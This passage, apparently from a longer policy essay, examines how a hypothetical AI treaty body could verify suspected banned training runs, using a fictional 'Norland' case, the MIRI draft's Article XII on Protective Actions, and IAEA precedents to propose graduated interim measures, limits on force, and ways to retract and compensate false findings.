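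Six years of requests would also be far too slow for an AI treaty. The IAEA could wait longer than an AI body could, because uranium particles last for decades. A treaty could fix the number of formal requests, perhaps at two, after which the Council must vote on whether the state has cooperated. Governments could still postpone the penalty to allow negotiations, but the state would know when to expect the finding.

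An attack on a data centre might harm verification even more than the attack on Iran's plants did. Bombs could destroy the evidence in Norland's chips, meters and logs while Norland kept a copy of the forbidden model on a few drives elsewhere. The treaty body should therefore store copies of the sealed logs and meter readings outside the country before it announces a finding.

A ban on attacking inspected sites would help only if governments were willing to enforce it. The IAEA's members had long ago declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and Grossi reminded the Board of this on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The MIRI draft offers even less protection, since it would let a member use force on credible evidence while inspectors were still waiting for access in Norland.

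## Acting before the finding and correcting a wrong one

A careful investigation of Norland could take months, and the IAEA spent six years on its questions to Iran. The suspected training run would have crossed the ban threshold in three days. If the treaty organisation waits for a finding before acting, a state can finish such a run before anyone stops it. But governments that act before a finding are relying on untested evidence.

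How much a delay matters depends on the size of the run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Norland's 4,000 chips would need almost nine days to do that much computation, and could have done less than a quarter of it in the two days without logs. That alone is hardly an emergency, but the same amount of computation can achieve more each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year.

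### Force under the MIRI draft

In its summary of the draft, MIRI describes Protective Actions as narrow, targeted operations for cases where other methods don't work, but the text of Article XII is less restrictive.

A member can act on "credible evidence" of prohibited AI development, even by a non-member, without asking the Council first. An earlier version, *Article XII*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same test. Both versions invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. According to the draft, AI threats are so large and fast that states may have to defend themselves in advance. Members can accept that reading among themselves, but a state that never signed has no reason to accept it.

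The action must also be necessary and proportionate. If inspectors can have Norland's chips switched off, bombing the chips isn't necessary. Attackers must limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

Under the draft, force is meant to be a last resort, but governments don't have to try milder steps first, such as sanctions or visa bans, in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The draft defines neither term. Its whole case for early action is that AI moves fast, so a government could call almost any case time-sensitive, including a three-day training run that would end before a visa ban took effect.

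The attacker must publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. In it, the attacker must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once the target meets them. It doesn't have to include any evidence. Readers of the rival's statement about Norland would learn which building the rival had bombed, but not why it believed anyone was training a model there.

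The action must end when the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat is over. The draft forbids using the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

In return, members promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or even sanctions. So if the evidence against an innocent Norland was credible but false, and the attack met the other conditions, Norland could only complain. Any member can complain of misuse, with the same deadlines for an answer as in any other dispute. If the Council finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, but the draft's list of responses doesn't include payment for the damage.

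### War on one government's judgement

The obvious objection is that one government's reading of the evidence could start a war, as it did in Iraq. Norland might have nuclear weapons, or an ally that has them and doesn't feel bound by a promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Similar agreements often leave force out of the text, but Scher and colleagues included it because they consider the threat of force essential to the agreement, and because a written rule can at least set limits.

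Scher and colleagues also answer the objection by arguing that waiting could be worse. The draft lets existing chips keep running, so a state that decided to break the agreement might need little time to build something dangerous. They think it might need a decade or more if the world scrapped its chips and chip factories. They add that the threat has to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would serve them.

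The reply is strong when a very large training run is under way and the state has locked inspectors out, but weak once the run has ended, because bombing the chips doesn't erase a model that someone has already copied.

The argument from deterrence also depends on accurate evidence. Suppose a state that cheats has a 50 percent chance of being attacked, and one that complies has a 30 percent chance because attackers act on poor evidence. Cheating then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk. Poor evidence also gives honest states a reason to hide their chips, since the treaty's register lists the location of every large cluster. Scher and colleagues themselves say one advantage of concentrating chips in declared sites is that other members could disable them more easily.

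A claim of emergency is easier to judge if we know how the accuser used the time it had. Israel told the United States about the suspected Syrian reactor in 2006, according to Findlay. Neither government told the IAEA before the bombing the following year, and American information indicated that the reactor wasn't yet operating. The attack therefore can't be described as a response to slow inspectors, though the two governments may have had good reasons for secrecy, such as a fear that Syria would rush to finish the reactor. An AI treaty could require a government that claims an emergency to state when it first had the evidence and whom it told.

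### Steps that inspectors can reverse

Some measures between waiting and bombing can stop a run, or make it visible, without a decision on whether anyone broke the treaty. The IAEA has a legal basis for something similar in Article 18 of the standard safeguards agreement, which lets the Board require a state to take "essential and urgent" action without delay, even if the Board hasn't found the state in non-compliance. Findlay cites a study which concludes that the state can't delay the required action by starting arbitration.

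Seals are the simplest such measure. The IAEA kept seals on equipment in Iran while the country's enrichment work was suspended. In 2005 a new Iranian government removed the seals at its uranium conversion plant and restarted work there, and in January 2006 it began removing seals from centrifuge equipment. Seals therefore reveal a restart but don't prevent it. That warning may leave months to respond at an enrichment plant, but at Norland it would leave about three days before the chips crossed the ban threshold. The treaty would therefore have to specify in advance what follows a broken seal.

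The MIRI draft offers stronger measures. It requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and it lets the technical body pause a declared training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

A less disruptive option is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than answering questions does, so Norland could disconnect its fast links and still serve most of its customers, though perhaps more slowly. This would stop working if someone learned to train well over slow links, which is one reason the draft restricts research on distributed training.

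Scher and colleagues also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Refusing to renew would have much the same effect as a strike on the data centre, without killing anyone, and could be reversed by renewing the licence. Secure versions don't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop them.

Reversible measures can become permanent if nobody has to renew them. Under the draft, the Director-General, acting alone, can make urgent changes to the training limits, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. An order to switch off chips could lapse in the same way. Under a consensus rule, Norland's ally on the Council could then end the order on day 30 by voting against renewal. Without an expiry date, a rival on the Council could keep the order in force indefinitely by voting against lifting it.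 Expiry seems less dangerous, provided inspectors use the 30 days to install a better meter.

### A ladder of measures

The table adds interim measures and rough percentages to the earlier scale of proof, and shows the harm each measure would do if Norland were innocent. The percentages are only illustrations, and a treaty would have to set its own.

| Measure | Certainty needed | Harm to an innocent Norland | Way back |
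|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and seal logs and meter readings | An anomaly; about 1% | A few hours of staff time | Return or delete the copies |
| Extra inspectors and a faster meter | Reasonable grounds; about 10% | Some risk to trade secrets | Inspectors leave |
| Disconnect fast links for up to 30 days | An anomaly, and inspectors can't verify current use | Slower service | Reconnect them |
| Switch chips off for up to 30 days | The same, and slower links are not enough | About $87,000 a day, plus lost customers | Switch them on |
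| Finding of an unreported run, with long-term monitoring | Above 50% | Damaged reputation; nervous investors | Published retraction |
| Sanctions or removal of chips | About 95% | Up to $125 million in chips, plus lost trade | Return the chips; the trade may not recover |
| Force | About 99%, with a banned run under way and no milder way to stop it | Deaths, and possibly war | None |

An order to switch off the chips can be justified even when a violation isn't probable, because its cost is limited. Switching them off for two weeks would cost Norland about $1.2 million in lost chip life. If a missed violation did $100 million of harm, the cost rule would justify the order at a probability of just over 1 percent, which is barely above the base rate in the earlier example. The order therefore also requires a specific anomaly. Otherwise, inspectors could close almost any site they found hard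 to monitor.

Any chips and drives taken from Norland should also stay sealed and intact until the case is closed, since they may hold the evidence that clears the country. This safeguard comes from the Libyan case. In January 2004 the United States and Britain wanted to remove Libya's centrifuge equipment and weapon designs before the IAEA had finished examining them. ElBaradei warned that he would tell the Board he could no longer do his job. The governments then agreed that the items would stay under the agency's seal and legal custody until it had finished its measurements and sampling.

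### The Norland case, day by day

Suppose Norland's meter sends its readings to the treaty organisation once a week, and count the days from the start of the high load.

The load ends on day 6, before anyone outside the site has seen the record. On day 7 the readings arrive, an inspector notices the flat line, and the rival makes its accusation. The two analysts who disagreed about such records would put the chance of a violation at 23 and 2 percent. Either figure is high enough to justify securing the records. Inspectors copy the logs, send a sealed copy abroad, and start recording what leaves the site over the network.

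Norland receives its notice on day 8 and has until day 13 to explain, which is long enough for unmonitored chips to complete a banned run. The existing meter is too slow to distinguish training from ordinary use, and a faster one won't arrive until day 11. Norland can switch its chips off for three days, at a cost of about $260,000, or disconnect the fast links. It disconnects the links. On day 11 the new meter shows ordinary customer traffic, and Norland reconnects them.

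On day 13 Norland explains the backlog of documents and hands over logs for four of the six days. Reruns over the following week confirm those logs. Suppose that on day 20 the staff put the chance of a violation at 20 percent, because the logs for two days are still missing. The rival then shows its memo to independent reviewers but not to Norland. Using the earlier figures, the memo raises the estimate to 33 percent, which justifies a search for a new model and an interview with the engineer, but not a finding.

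On day 21 the rival announces that its evidence is credible and that it may strike. It could make a case under Article XII, but the ladder rules out a strike because inspectors are at the site and can see that no banned run is under way.

On day 28 the rival lets Norland see the memo. Norland can't discredit it, and the estimate rises to 67 percent. The Council finds that Norland more likely than not trained a model without reporting it. It orders a year of extra monitoring but leaves the chips in place and running.

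None of this stopped the suspected run, because the readings arrived too late. With live readings, inspectors could have had the fast links disconnected at the end of day 2, when the chips had done at most 7 × 10^23 FLOP, still below the banned level. Even then, they could not have enforced the much lower limit on retraining an old model, since 4,000 chips pass it in seven hours. Any procedure that waits for a human decision would probably be too slow to enforce that limit, so it depends on measures already in place, such as slow links.

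### Reopening a finding

Suppose that in October the engineer admits he forged the memo, and a customer finds a backup of the missing jobs. Rerunning the jobs gives matching results. Norland lost some logs, but it didn't train anything, so the Council's finding was false.

The MIRI draft has no procedure for reopening a finding. Norland could raise the matter as a concern about how the agreement works, but the Council would probably need consensus to reverse itself, so a single member could keep a false finding in force. One solution is to let the finding expire after a year unless the Council adopts it again on the current evidence. Another is to let an independent panel suspend it when important evidence is discredited.

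Some errors would affect many cases at once. In the earlier example, two independent flags from a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate made a violation 78 percent likely. If engineers later discover that the true rate is 20 percent, the same two flags make a violation only 19 percent likely. The treaty body should therefore record which detector and sources each finding relied on, and recalculate every affected case without waiting for a state to ask.

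### Returning to compliance

A state that did break the rules also needs a way to be recognised as compliant again, and the IAEA has no set procedure for this. Findlay reports that the Secretariat has never formally determined that a state has returned to full compliance. It usually just lists the state among the compliant ones in its annual report. For Romania and South Korea, it told the Board what each state had done to correct the problem, and the Board accepted this without a resolution. South Korea received the agency's most favourable conclusion in the report for 2007, three years after its case began.

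Libya came closest to a formal clearance. In September 2008, four years after the Board's finding and after further inspections, Director General ElBaradei reported that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage". In a resolution, the Board welcomed Libya's cooperation and supported a return to routine inspections, but didn't declare Libya back in compliance. According to Findlay, the United States also wanted the resolution to set a precedent that the Board, not the Director General, decides when a state has returned to compliance, because it feared that ElBaradei might clear Iran too early.

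Accusing states may also resist closing a case because they need it to stay open. Findlay writes that in early 2003 the United States opposed closing the file on Iraq's past nuclear violations because doing so would have weakened its argument for an invasion. In 2009 American diplomats were discussing with the Secretariat how to get Iraq formally declared compliant. The Board never issued such a declaration, and the case ended with a letter from the Director General to the Security Council.

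The Libya report made one distinction worth copying. The agency called a state's account "consistent" if it agreed with everything the agency knew, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little information to confirm it but nothing credible contradicted it. Before the backup turned up, Norland's account was consistent for four days and not inconsistent for two. "Confirmed" and "uncontradicted" would be easier to read. But neither term would be enough for Norland after October, because neither distinguishes a state that corrected a violation from a state that never committed one.

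### Retraction and compensation

Norland should get a statement that the finding was wrong, explaining which evidence failed. The statement should be published as prominently as the finding and sent to everyone who received it. Governments have occasionally done something like this. The United States did so over Kumchang-ri, but not over yellow rain.

The MIRI draft does not entitle a cleared state to compensation. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes slightly further by requiring the Council to consider whether a state that abused its right to request a challenge inspection should pay some of the cost. But this rule covers only bad faith, and the rival may have believed the forged memo was real.

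A simpler rule would repay a state for the measured cost of interim steps whenever its case ends without a finding of breach, or with one that the Council later withdraws. Nobody would have to admit fault. Norland's bill for disconnecting its links would be small. Some guilty states would be paid because inspectors couldn't prove the breach, so the treaty could reduce payments to a state that caused the doubt by losing its own records. Under the draft, Council members fund the regular budget, so the United States and China would pay for measures that proved unnecessary. Having to pay would make them more careful about ordering such measures, but perhaps also less willing to clear a state afterwards.

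A body might have reasons besides money not to admit a false accusation. The governments that would have to reverse the finding are usually the ones that voted for it. The staff may fear that nobody will believe their next report. Explaining the mistake may expose an informant, and if someone has used force, an admission would help the victim argue that the attack was illegal. Innocence also rarely becomes certain. Norland was lucky that a customer had kept a backup, and without it the Council could have kept calling the finding reasonable.

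The IAEA has had little practice at correcting wrong findings, since none of the formal findings among Findlay's eight cases is known to have been false, although Syria long disputed the one against it. The best-known false accusations about weapons came from governments, which had no procedure for withdrawing them. An AI treaty could require a government that publicly accuses another to correct the record publicly if the treaty body later rejects the charge. The treaty body could enforce this by giving less weight to that government's later reports until it makes the correction.
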